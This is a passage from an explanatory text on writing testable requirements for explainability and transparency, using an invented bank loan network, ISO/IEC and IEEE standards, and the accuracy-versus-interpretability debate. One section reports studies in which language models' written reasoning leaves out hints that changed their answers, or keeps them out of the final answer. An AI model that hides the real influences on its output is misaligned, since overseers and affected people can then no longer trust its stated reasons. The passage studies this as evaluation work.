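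A counterfactual can be true but incomplete. The sentence about the 31,000 leaves out the postcode, to which the Shapley method gave the larger share. There are usually many counterfactuals, and which of them is the smallest change depends on how the analyst compares, say, 4,000 of income with six more months in a job. Some are also useless to the applicant because they require something impossible or impractical, such as being ten years older or moving house.

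A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate an opaque one. The analyst runs the network on many applications, records its flags, and trains a small decision tree to predict those flags instead of the real defaults. A reader can then study the tree in place of the network. A surrogate fitted to all applications gives a global explanation. Some methods, such as LIME, fit a surrogate to small variations on one application, which gives a local explanation.

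### The fidelity trap

What a reader can learn about a model from a surrogate depends on how well the surrogate matches it. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two give the same output. ISO/IEC's draft has a similar term, "behavioural accuracy", for how well the outcomes an explanation suggests fit the system's actual decisions. Suppose the developer's decision tree flags 700 of the 10,000 applicants, and the network also flags 520 of those.

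| | Tree flags | Tree does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flags | 520 | 420 | 940 |
| Network does not flag | 180 | 8,880 | 9,060 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The tree agrees with the network on 520 + 8,880 = 9,400 applicants, so its fidelity is 94%. However, a surrogate that flags nobody would score 90.6%, as would an officer who always writes "no flag".

Refused applicants want to know why the network flagged them, and the tree does much worse at reproducing those flags. It matches 520 of the network's 940 flags, or 55%. For the other 420 applicants, the tree predicts no flag, so the letter program can't use it to explain why the network flagged them. The tree's own flags are also unreliable, since the network flags only 520 of the 700 applicants the tree flags, or 74%.

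The bank should therefore ask for these two shares instead of overall fidelity. They correspond to recall and precision, measured against the network's flags rather than the actual defaults.

Even a surrogate that matches every flag may use different inputs from the model it imitates. If nearly everyone in certain postcodes has a low income, a tree that uses only income can closely match a network that uses only postcodes. The auditor can tell them apart by changing only the postcode in each application, which will change the network's flags but not the tree's.

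### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about systems that process language, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued that the two must be kept separate and warned against using people's judgement of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. For example, a rejection letter that cites a low income will convince most applicants even if the network ignored their income, while one that correctly cites their postcode may seem absurd to them.

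The auditor therefore has to check with applicants whether they understand the letter, because only they can show this. To test whether the letter is true, the auditor has to change the network's inputs and observe the output. A satisfaction survey doesn't measure either, although the supplier may well offer satisfied customers as evidence.

In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) list faithfulness among the technical points an auditor should check, and honesty among the psychological ones. The honesty check is needed because a designer can mislead people with true statements. If a bank's decision depended on an applicant's debts, income and postcode, the bank could always mention only the debts, because nobody will complain about those. Langer and colleagues note that the bank's and the applicant's interests may diverge here, since whoever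 runs a system may want explanations that steer people.

Leue and colleagues want to define explanations so that only "provably correct" information counts as one. They argue that this is achievable because a system corresponds to models from which one can deduce correct explanations, though they concede that models of its surroundings are never completely correct. Their argument suits a traffic controller or a coffee machine, whose designers wrote down its rules, but nobody wrote down the rules of the bank's network. The 12,100 multiplications behind a flag are a provably correct account of it, but no applicant could use them, and any summary short enough for a letter leaves most of them out. One more run of the network can prove or disprove a counterfactual. For other explanations, the bank can demand a measured error rate.

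### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its own reasons without a post hoc method. Many recent models produce a long text of intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank let such a model assess applications and write the refusal letters, the letters would be fluent and plausible, but the bank would still have to find out whether they were faithful.

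Researchers test this by planting a known influence. They give a model a multiple-choice question, add a hint that points to a particular answer, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful account of the reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

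*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a professor's supposed opinion, a reminder of an earlier answer and apparently leaked information. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases and the earlier answer in 35.5%. A model's training method and family predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

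A supplier could therefore choose a model with a fairly good record, but the score also depends on the marking method. Young reports that three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A contract that requires "90% faithful reasoning" has to specify the marking method as well as the hints.

A further problem with the bank's letters is that applicants would see only the final text, not the intermediate steps. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined the final text and the intermediate steps separately in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint.

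| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the intermediate steps and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the intermediate steps | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

These shares are uncertain. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", and a text thousands of words long may well contain "pattern" or "source" for reasons unrelated to the hint. Short answers have less room for any keyword, so some of the gap may reflect length rather than concealment. A model may also have reached the suggested answer through its own mistake, in which case there was no influence from the hint to report. Still, the gap is large and varies greatly between models. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in the intermediate steps in 19.6% of its cases, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

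If the bank used a language model, the auditor would need the intermediate steps as well as the letters, since the letters could omit something that the steps include. The auditor could also copy the researchers' method by adding a line such as "The branch manager advises refusal" to some old applications. They would then count how many letters mentioned the manager in the cases where the decision changed. A high proportion would show that the model reports this kind of influence. It might still omit others, such as the applicant's surname, so the auditor should test several kinds.

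### The finished requirement

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) offers a guideline for wording explainability requirements, based on earlier literature, three interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. Among other things, a requirement should cover a single aspect and state who does what and when. The paper also presents a tool in which a language model helps apply the guideline. Of the requirements written with the tool, the one developers found least helpful for implementation called for explanations that would make the interface of a mathematics app "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how to check the result.

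The guideline leaves out correctness, although the surveyed practitioners ranked it very highly, because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement reflects what the stakeholders need. The bank has to establish that by asking applicants and the auditor. It then replaces "explainable" with four requirements, each covering one aspect:

> (1) When the bank refuses an application that the network has flagged, the letter must name one to three entries in the application as the reasons for the flag, and one change to those entries that would have prevented it. (2) The auditor must have the system write a letter for every application flagged in the accuracy test, then rerun the network on each one with altered entries. Making the change named in the letter must remove the flag every time. Setting the named entries to typical values must remove it in at least 95% of cases. Setting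 all the other entries to typical values instead must leave it in place in at least 90% of cases. A typical value is the median among unflagged applications or, for non-numeric entries, the most common value. (3) The auditor must contact refused applicants, drawn at random from all those who received such a letter, until 200 have answered two questions with the letter in front of them: which entry was a reason for the flag, and which change would have prevented it. Each question must have four options, with the wrong ones taken from other applicants' letters. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the share who answer both correctly must be at least 80%. (4) The developer must give the auditor a decision tree with at most 16 leaves. On the 10,000 applications in the accuracy test, the tree must flag at least 90% of those the network flags, and the network must flag at least 90% of those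 the tree flags. The auditor must complete all tests by 31 January 2027.

In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) dispute the usual classification of explainability as a non-functional requirement. The bank's text supports both views, since its first requirement is functional and the other three are not.

The two tests with typical values catch different faults. The network flagged one applicant only for the postcode. If that applicant's letter mentions only income, setting income to a typical value leaves the flag in place, so the letter fails the first test. If the letter to the applicant with the 24% chance also mentions only income, it passes the first test, because a typical income would lower the estimate to 14% and remove the flag. It fails the second test, because keeping the applicant's income and making everything else typical lowers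 the estimate to 10%, which also removes the flag. A letter that names both income and postcode passes both tests.

A letter that listed all 20 entries would also pass both tests, so the first requirement allows no more than three. This limit also affects the choice of model. If many flags each resulted from ten small disadvantages, no letter with three reasons could be faithful, and the developer would have to build a different network. The thresholds of 95% and 90% leave room for a few such applicants. With the 940 flags in the example, letters must pass the first test in at least 893 cases and the second in at least 846.

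An applicant who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting both questions right. The wrong options have to come from other people's letters because many applicants would choose income without reading their own letter, and options such as "your handwriting" would make the right answer obvious. With 200 answers, the pass mark is 172. The auditor should also report how many people didn't reply, since those who struggle with official letters are probably less likely to answer questions about one.

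The developer's tree clearly fails the fourth requirement, scoring 55% and 74% when the bank demands 90%. A larger tree might match the network better, but with hundreds of leaves it would be nearly as hard to read as the network. If no tree of 16 leaves can reach 90%, the developer has to say so, and the bank must decide whether to accept a poorer overview or a simpler model.

Changing entries one by one can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 11 years in the same job. The network's training data included no such people, so its output for them is poor evidence of how it treats real people. The auditor should set these cases aside and report how many there were. If there are many, the test needs better replacement values, such as the typical time in a job for people of the applicant's age.

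More than one set of reasons may pass the tests for the same applicant, and the developer could program the letters to use the set least likely to cause complaints. The bank can prevent this by setting a fixed rule, such as naming the entries with the largest Shapley values, though it should then expect some unwelcome letters. If many of them name the postcode, the requirement is working as intended, and the bank will have to decide whether it wants a model that refuses people because of where they live.

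The change named in a letter applies only to the network that made the decision. If the bank retrains the network in March, an applicant refused in February who has since raised their income to 31,000 may be refused again. The letter should therefore say that the change would have prevented this flag but does not guarantee the outcome of the next application. The auditor could add a third question to check whether applicants understand this.

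Like the accuracy requirement, these four cover only the network's flags. To explain the whole system's decision, the bank would have to make officers record their reasons when they decide, and then include those reasons in the letter. The auditor can't rerun an officer's decision with a different postcode on the form, so the bank would have less evidence that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

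## Writing and testing a transparency requirement

The last adjective in the bank's draft is "transparent". Some catalogues use it to mean that the reasons behind a decision are available, but standards bodies mostly use it to mean disclosure. An applicant may know exactly why the network flagged them without knowing that an officer could have overruled the flag. A transparency requirement has to state who receives which information, when, and in what form.

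### A property or a degree

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) puts explainability and transparency under separate headings and defines transparency twice. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to them in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. "The bank shall be transparent" is therefore a stricter requirement than "the system shall be transparent", because only the first requires the information to be understandable. It also covers facts about the bank that won't be in the developer's documents, such as whether managers discourage officers from overruling flags.

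ISO/IEC 25059, the 2023 quality model, defines transparency as a degree rather than a property that a system either has or lacks, so an auditor needs a scale and a threshold to judge it. Suppose the contract lists 20 pieces of information and the developer delivers 17. On a yes-or-no reading the developer has failed, while on a scale it has scored 85%, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. A score lets the bank compare two suppliers, but it hides which items are missing. The three missing items could be phone numbers, or they could be the error rates, the list of inputs and the source of the training data. A bank that uses a score should also name the items that the developer must deliver.

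The verbs also differ. Information is "made available" in the 2022 definition and "communicated" in the 2023 one, while stakeholders "receive" it in the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). The bank could meet the first wording, and NIST's definition, by publishing the information on a web page. The second wording suggests sending a letter, and the bank would fail to meet the third if the letter went to an old address.

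ISO lists transparency under usability in its description of product quality and under satisfaction in its description of quality in use. An auditor can check the usability part before launch, for example by looking for a guide on the officer's screen, but checking satisfaction requires people who have used the system. The same standard describes a system with low transparency as one whose internal workings are difficult to inspect from outside. A developer who sends everyone an accurate leaflet but lets nobody examine the network would do badly by that description, despite doing well by the definition, which concerns communication.

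### What there is to disclose

These definitions do not specify which information is "appropriate". The taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, is meant to help with that choice. It lists the kinds of information a stakeholder might need and sorts them into four levels.

| Level | Examples of what it covers | A disclosure from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | The network flags about 9 in 100 applicants for refusal, and some of them may turn to more expensive lenders |
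| System | Governance, intended and precluded uses, logging, comparison with alternatives | Officers may use the flags for personal loans but not for mortgages |
| Model | Type of technology, features, computing hardware, functional correctness | The model is a neural network with 20 inputs that catches 60% of defaulters |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | The training records cover only people who received a loan |

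The levels help divide the work between the developer and the bank. The developer knows the model best, but only the bank can describe what happens to refused customers or how it collected the loan records. The headings also prompt disclosures a supplier might prefer to avoid. Under "comparison with alternative systems", for example, the bank would have to disclose that approving everyone is 92.0% accurate, compared with 92.2% for its network.

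A contract that requires the developer to follow ISO/IEC 12792 must also specify which disclosures to make and to whom, because the standard only lists possible ones. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest borrowing a rule from financial reporting that information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. By this rule, an officer needs to know how often flags are wrong, because that affects whether to overrule one. The make of the computer that trained the network wouldn't affect the officer's decisions, though it might matter to someone estimating the bank's electricity use.

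### IEEE's levels for each audience

The engineering association IEEE's standard IEEE 7001 (2021) sets "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, organized by audience. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each of five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings.

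*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers software such as loan recommendation systems as well as robots. The paper gives shortened versions of the levels for robots, and the table adapts the levels for accident investigators to the bank. Level 0 means no transparency, and each higher level includes the ones below it.

| Level | For a robot, in the draft | At the bank |
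|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the situation around the robot and can play it back | The system keeps a copy of what the officer saw on the screen |
| 2 | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with date and time | A log records each application, the officer's commands and the flag, with date and time |
| 3 | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The log uses a standard format and includes the decision to lend or refuse |
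| 4 | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions | The log also includes the reasons for each flag and each refusal |
| 5 | The designers supply tools for visualising the log | The developer supplies a program for searching and charting the log |

At each level, the auditor checks whether the feature is demonstrably present. IEEE therefore measures the degree of transparency through a series of yes-or-no questions, which avoids arguments about what a score of 85% means. Level 4 is harder to judge than the others because the auditor also has to check the logged reasons with the tests from the explainability requirement.

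For end users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if...?". Level 5 is undefined. These levels are not cumulative, so a designer may supply the interactive version without the manual.

A supplier can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for a single group, which may require only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading. They recommend that suppliers state a level for every group and give reasons for not going higher. In their example, the maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner stops at level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The bank could not say that its system does not learn, because it retrains its network.

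A refused applicant doesn't fit any of the five groups well. The officer is the user, and a member of the public may be entitled to know only that a machine is involved and what data it collects, so the bank has to add applicants as a sixth group.

The draft also defines transparency differently from ISO. It requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. ISO's definition for systems does not explicitly require honesty or a meaningful form, but it covers more subjects. The electricity used in training would count as transparency information under ISO's definition, but hardly under IEEE's, because it did not cause anyone's refusal. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts, so a contract that cites both bodies needs to specify whose definition applies.

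### Who receives what

The bank replaces the word "transparent" with a table and a set of tests. The table omits the reasons for each flag because the explainability requirement already covers them.

| Who | What | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | That a computer program may flag the application, which kinds of data it uses, and that an officer decides | Before submitting the application | At most 100 words on the form, above the "submit" button |
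| Refused applicant | Whether the program flagged the application, how to correct wrong data, and how to ask for a review | With the refusal | One paragraph in the letter |
| Loan officer | What a flag means, how many flagged applicants would have repaid, and what the flags are not for | Before first use, and before any new version goes live | A two-page guide, linked from the screen |
| Auditor | The network, the training records, all four counts from the accuracy test, and a level 4 log | Within ten working days of a request | Files that a program can read, on the bank's premises |
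| Regulator | Changes to the network, error rates, complaints and reviews | By 31 March each year | A report signed by a named director |
| General public | The network's purpose, its kinds of input, its recall and precision, and where to report a fault | Before first use, with updates within 30 days of any change | A web page that needs no login |

> The developer shall supply the information for the officer's guide and the network for the auditor. The bank shall supply everything else and deliver all items as the table states. The auditor shall carry out three tests by 31 January 2027. (1) Delivery: for applications received in December 2026, the notice shall have appeared on the form in at least 99% of cases, and at least 99% of refusal letters shall contain the paragraph. All other items due by then shall have arrived on time. (2) Truth and completeness: the documents shall contain every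 item in the table and no false statements. (3) Understanding: the auditor shall give 200 randomly chosen refused applicants their letter to look at and ask them whether a program flagged their application and how to ask for a review. The auditor shall ask 40 randomly chosen officers how many of every 100 flagged applicants would have repaid. Each question shall have four options. In each group, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the share who answer everything correctly shall be at least 80%.

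The bank and the developer have separate duties because the developer can write a good guide but can't make the bank distribute it. If the bank sends 940 refusal letters that month, at least 931 must contain the paragraph. In the third test, the pass marks are again 172 of the 200 applicants and 37 of the 40 officers.

The right answer to the officers' question is about 49 in 100 (460 of 940). Officers need to know this for their work, because an officer who believes that nearly everyone with a flag would default has little reason to overrule a flag.

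### Published, true and understood

The three tests are separate because a document can pass any one and fail another. The bank could send every applicant a 60-page description of the network that is accurate but understood by hardly anyone. It could publish a clear page that falsely says the network ignores postcodes. Or it could write a clear and correct guide for officers and forget to distribute it.

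The delivery test takes the least effort. A program can search the letters for the required paragraph, and the system's records show when the form displayed the notice, but neither check shows that anyone read the text.

To test whether the statements are true, the auditor has to compare them with the system. The auditor can check a claim about postcodes by rerunning the network, as with the refusal letters, and can recalculate the error rates from the four counts. The network the auditor tests must also be the one the bank is running. For this, ISO/IEC's 2024 draft of the taxonomy defines a digital fingerprint, a sequence of bits calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, so if the fingerprints of the auditor's file and the bank's file match, the files are the same.

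The bank might accept the supplier's word for some statements, such as how much electricity training used, but it would want a third party to confirm others, such as the error rates. ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes a declaration, in which a supplier attests to its own compliance, from certification by a third party.

Completeness is harder to judge than truth. If the bank's page stated only that the network is 92.2% accurate, it would be true, but it would omit that the network misses 40% of defaulters. Nobody can publish everything about a system, so a page can only be complete relative to a list of required items. The table therefore lists recall and precision instead of "performance information".

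Testing understanding requires questioning the recipients, as with the refusal letters. The auditor doesn't need to be questioned, because an auditor who can reproduce the error rates from the files has evidently understood them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Suppose the bank is also choosing a supplier for its language-model assistant. It could consult the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that develop foundation models (large models that other firms adapt to many tasks). The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

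The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

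The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies revealed least about how they built their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer can't tell how much that overlap has inflated the published accuracy figures.

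The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't directly measure a loss of transparency. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team made several of them stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed. Still, there is other evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. AI21 Labs published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

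The Index performs the first of the three tests and part of the second, since it checks disclosures against a fixed list. Scorers judge whether a company has disclosed enough, but they do not measure its electricity use or inspect its training data to check whether the disclosure is true, or ask customers whether they understood it. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming who has it, such as the cloud provider that ran the training. This rewards candour, but a score of 95 can include points for figures the company did not provide.

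The bank can use the Index to see which questions a supplier hasn't answered. It shouldn't rely on the scores to judge a current model, because the researchers assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

### Seeing without knowing

If the bank published the network itself, anyone could download the entire model as a file of 12,100 weights, but a refused applicant who opened it would learn nothing about their refusal. In their 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more generally that looking inside a system does not by itself produce understanding or the power to change anything. They also point out that an organisation can hide what matters by releasing so much material that nobody finds it.

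The group that drafted IEEE 7001 faced the same difficulty. Winfield and colleagues ask whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand how it behaves as a whole, and they leave the question open. By ISO's 2023 definition, the answer depends on whether 12,100 numbers are "appropriate information" for the person receiving them, which they clearly aren't for an applicant.

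A company that publishes its model's weights may also leave out much that an expert would want to know. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release the weights of their flagship models, yet Wan and colleagues gave them an average of only 30 points. Companies with open weights scored higher as a group than the others, so openness is a fairly good sign, but it doesn't replace the other disclosures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Without that recipe, outsiders who run a model can't establish what it was trained on.

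The usual reply to the objection is that auditors and researchers can use the weights even if laypeople cannot. With the weights, a consumer group could run the network on thousands of invented applications that differ only in postcode. It could do the same through an online service that returned flags, but the bank could limit the number of tries or shut the service down. If the group found that the network penalised certain streets, applicants there would benefit without having to examine the weights themselves.

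This reply is right about experts who are free to investigate and have somewhere to report their findings, but many are not in that position. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes researchers who find flaws in AI systems but lack legal protection and an established way to report them. Many don't report what they find, or tell only one of several affected companies. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that protects good-faith research, rewards for finding flaws, and a centre that passes reports on. The bank's web page already has to say where to report a fault, and the bank could add a promise not to sue people who test the network in good faith.

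The auditor is better placed, because the contract gives the auditor the files and the authority to fail the system. But the auditor's access doesn't help an applicant who wants to request a review next week. The bank therefore needs both the files for the auditor and the paragraph in the letter, and a good result on one can't offset a failure on the other.

### What the bank may withhold

ISO/IEC's 2022 definitions come with a warning that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. The taxonomy also has a clause on constraints. Security, privacy and confidentiality requirements all limit what the bank can disclose.

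Publishing the weights could create a security problem. A dishonest loan broker could run the network with different entries until the flag disappeared, then advise a client to claim a year in a job instead of eight months. Winfield and colleagues note that withholding information is often a first line of defence. It would protect the bank only weakly, since applicants already learn from their refusal letters which changes would have removed a flag. But each letter covers only one applicant, and anyone with the weights could find such changes for every applicant.

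Privacy limits what the bank can disclose about its training data. The auditor needs the loan records, but publishing them would expose the debts of past customers. Even without names, a table of defaults by postcode could identify the only borrower in a small village.

Confidentiality mainly protects the developer, who may sell a similar network to other banks. It is also the easiest limit to abuse. ISO/IEC's 2024 draft defines confidential data as data meant for restricted use that only a limited number of people can access. By that definition, a developer could make almost anything confidential by restricting access to it.

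The table deals with most of these conflicts by giving different people different amounts of detail. The auditor sees the weights and the records on the bank's premises, and the public sees the error rates. For the remaining cases, the bank adds a rule:

> Before an item in the table is due, anyone withholding it shall tell the auditor what it is, whom disclosure would harm, and whether the ground is security, privacy or confidentiality. The public web page shall list every item withheld from the public and the ground for withholding it. Nobody may withhold an item from the auditor on the ground of confidentiality.

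Under this rule, readers of the web page can see that the precision figure is missing and that the developer calls it confidential. The auditor, who has the figure, can then ask what harm publishing it would do.

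## Checking whether the four requirements conflict or can replace one another

The bank now has testable requirements for accuracy, interpretability, explainability and transparency. Developers who have passed the tests for one requirement will hope that the result counts towards another, and the bank may find that no model passes all four sets of tests.

### Each property without the others

The table describes five invented loan systems. For any two properties, each appears without the other in at least one system.

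| System | Accurate | Interpretable | Explainable to applicants | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret neural network, with no reasons in the refusal letters | Yes | No | No | No |
| A published rule: refuse anyone who started their job less than a year ago | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A good scorecard in a safe, with no reasons in the letters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A network with published weights, test results and complaints procedure, but no reasons in the letters | Yes | No | No | Yes |
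| A secret network with refusal letters that pass the bank's tests | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Accurate but opaque models are easy to find. One is TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. It was trained on a huge number of mostly artificial tables, and it can use the bank's past loans as examples to predict new cases without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of its internal workings, attributes its opacity to its transformer architecture, which large language models also use.

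Anyone can follow the published rule, but it can still be inaccurate. Suppose it flags 1,300 of the 10,000 applicants, and 160 of those flagged would default. Its recall is 20% and its precision 12%, so it fails the accuracy requirement by a wide margin.

An officer who opened the safe could work out why the scorecard flagged an applicant, but the applicant never learns the reason. The tested letters give applicants true reasons, while the bank hides everything else, including its error rates.

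Some of the properties still tend to go together. A bank with a scorecard can copy the reasons for a refusal from the card, so it doesn't need Shapley values. It can also stop requiring a 16-leaf tree that imitates the model, because the model itself fits on one sheet. It still has to test whether applicants understand its refusal letters.

Disclosure also helps with explanation, because an outsider who has the model can check whether the letters are true. But interpretability can make disclosure harder, because a dishonest loan broker could exploit a readable card more easily than published weights.

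### The claim that interpretability costs accuracy

Many people expect an interpretable model to predict less accurately. The best-known source for this view is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) by the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

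In Breiman's figures, the accuracy lost by using a single decision tree instead of a random forest varies by dataset. On a diabetes dataset, the tree misclassified 25.3% of cases and the forest 24.2%. On a dataset of alphabet letters, the tree misclassified 12.4% and the forest 3.4%. A bank could not use the average of these two differences to predict how much accuracy it would lose on its own data.

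Breiman wanted people to put prediction first and then extract information from the accurate model. Many have done so. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes practitioners who hesitate to give up the accuracy of opaque models and prefer to construct explanations afterwards.

Cynthia Rudin replied in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Rudin argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income or age, complex and simple models often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. An interpretable model also helps analysts find errors in the data, so the next version can be more accurate than an opaque model.

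One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. It predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. This is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because another opaque model might predict more accurately from the same records.

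### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the effect into an argument for simple models. They define the Rashomon set as

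R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the smallest loss, and θ is the extra loss allowed. The set contains every model whose loss is at most θ greater than that of f̂.

A larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose that 1 in 100 models in F is good enough, and that 500 models in F are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of F, the chance that at least one of them is good enough would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only 1 model in 100,000 were good enough, the chance would be about 0.5%.

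Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so their more realistic proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. The second is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of F, even a large Rashomon set may contain none of them.

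Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so the bank can't use the theorem to establish that a good scorecard exists. The theorem does come with a useful hint that the set may well be large when several quite different methods perform about equally well on the same data. In that case, searching the set for a readable model is worthwhile. Running a few standard methods also takes less work than searching for the best possible scorecard.

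The argument depends on the choice of loss. If the bank counted every wrong decision equally and accepted an extra 0.2 percentage points of error, the set would include "approve everyone", which is 92.0% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the bank's model. This rule is as simple as a model can be, but it would be useless. If the bank measured loss in money instead, the rule would not be in the set for any sensible θ, because approving everyone costs the bank more than twice as much as using the model.

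### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case from the 1990s that became the standard warning about opaque models. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network predicted best, but another model, a readable list of rules, included the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

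The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and often sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they feared that it had learned similar patterns nobody knew about, so they chose logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, although it predicted less well.

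Caruana and colleagues then showed that a better model could still be readable. They used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A doctor can look at the curve for age or the effect of asthma separately. Their version also included some pairs of inputs. They compared models on records of 14,199 patients by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

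| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The readable models scored highest here, and a doctor could see the asthma effect and remove it. Removing it would probably lower the AUC on these records, because the asthma patients in them did die less often. A hospital that judged the models only by their test scores would therefore prefer the version that keeps the effect, even though it is dangerous.

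### Newer comparisons

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, like the bank's). After 68,500 runs, they found "no strict trade-off" for such data. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and a neural GAM called IGANN stood out in these results because no other GAM was both more accurate and more readable than either of them.

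The study refutes only the strict claim that a readable model must predict worse. A readable model can still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model. It compared ten models trained to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. With the main set of questions, TabICL, a foundation model for tables, had the highest AUC, 0.8440. The EBM had 0.8430 and plain logistic regression had 0.8405.

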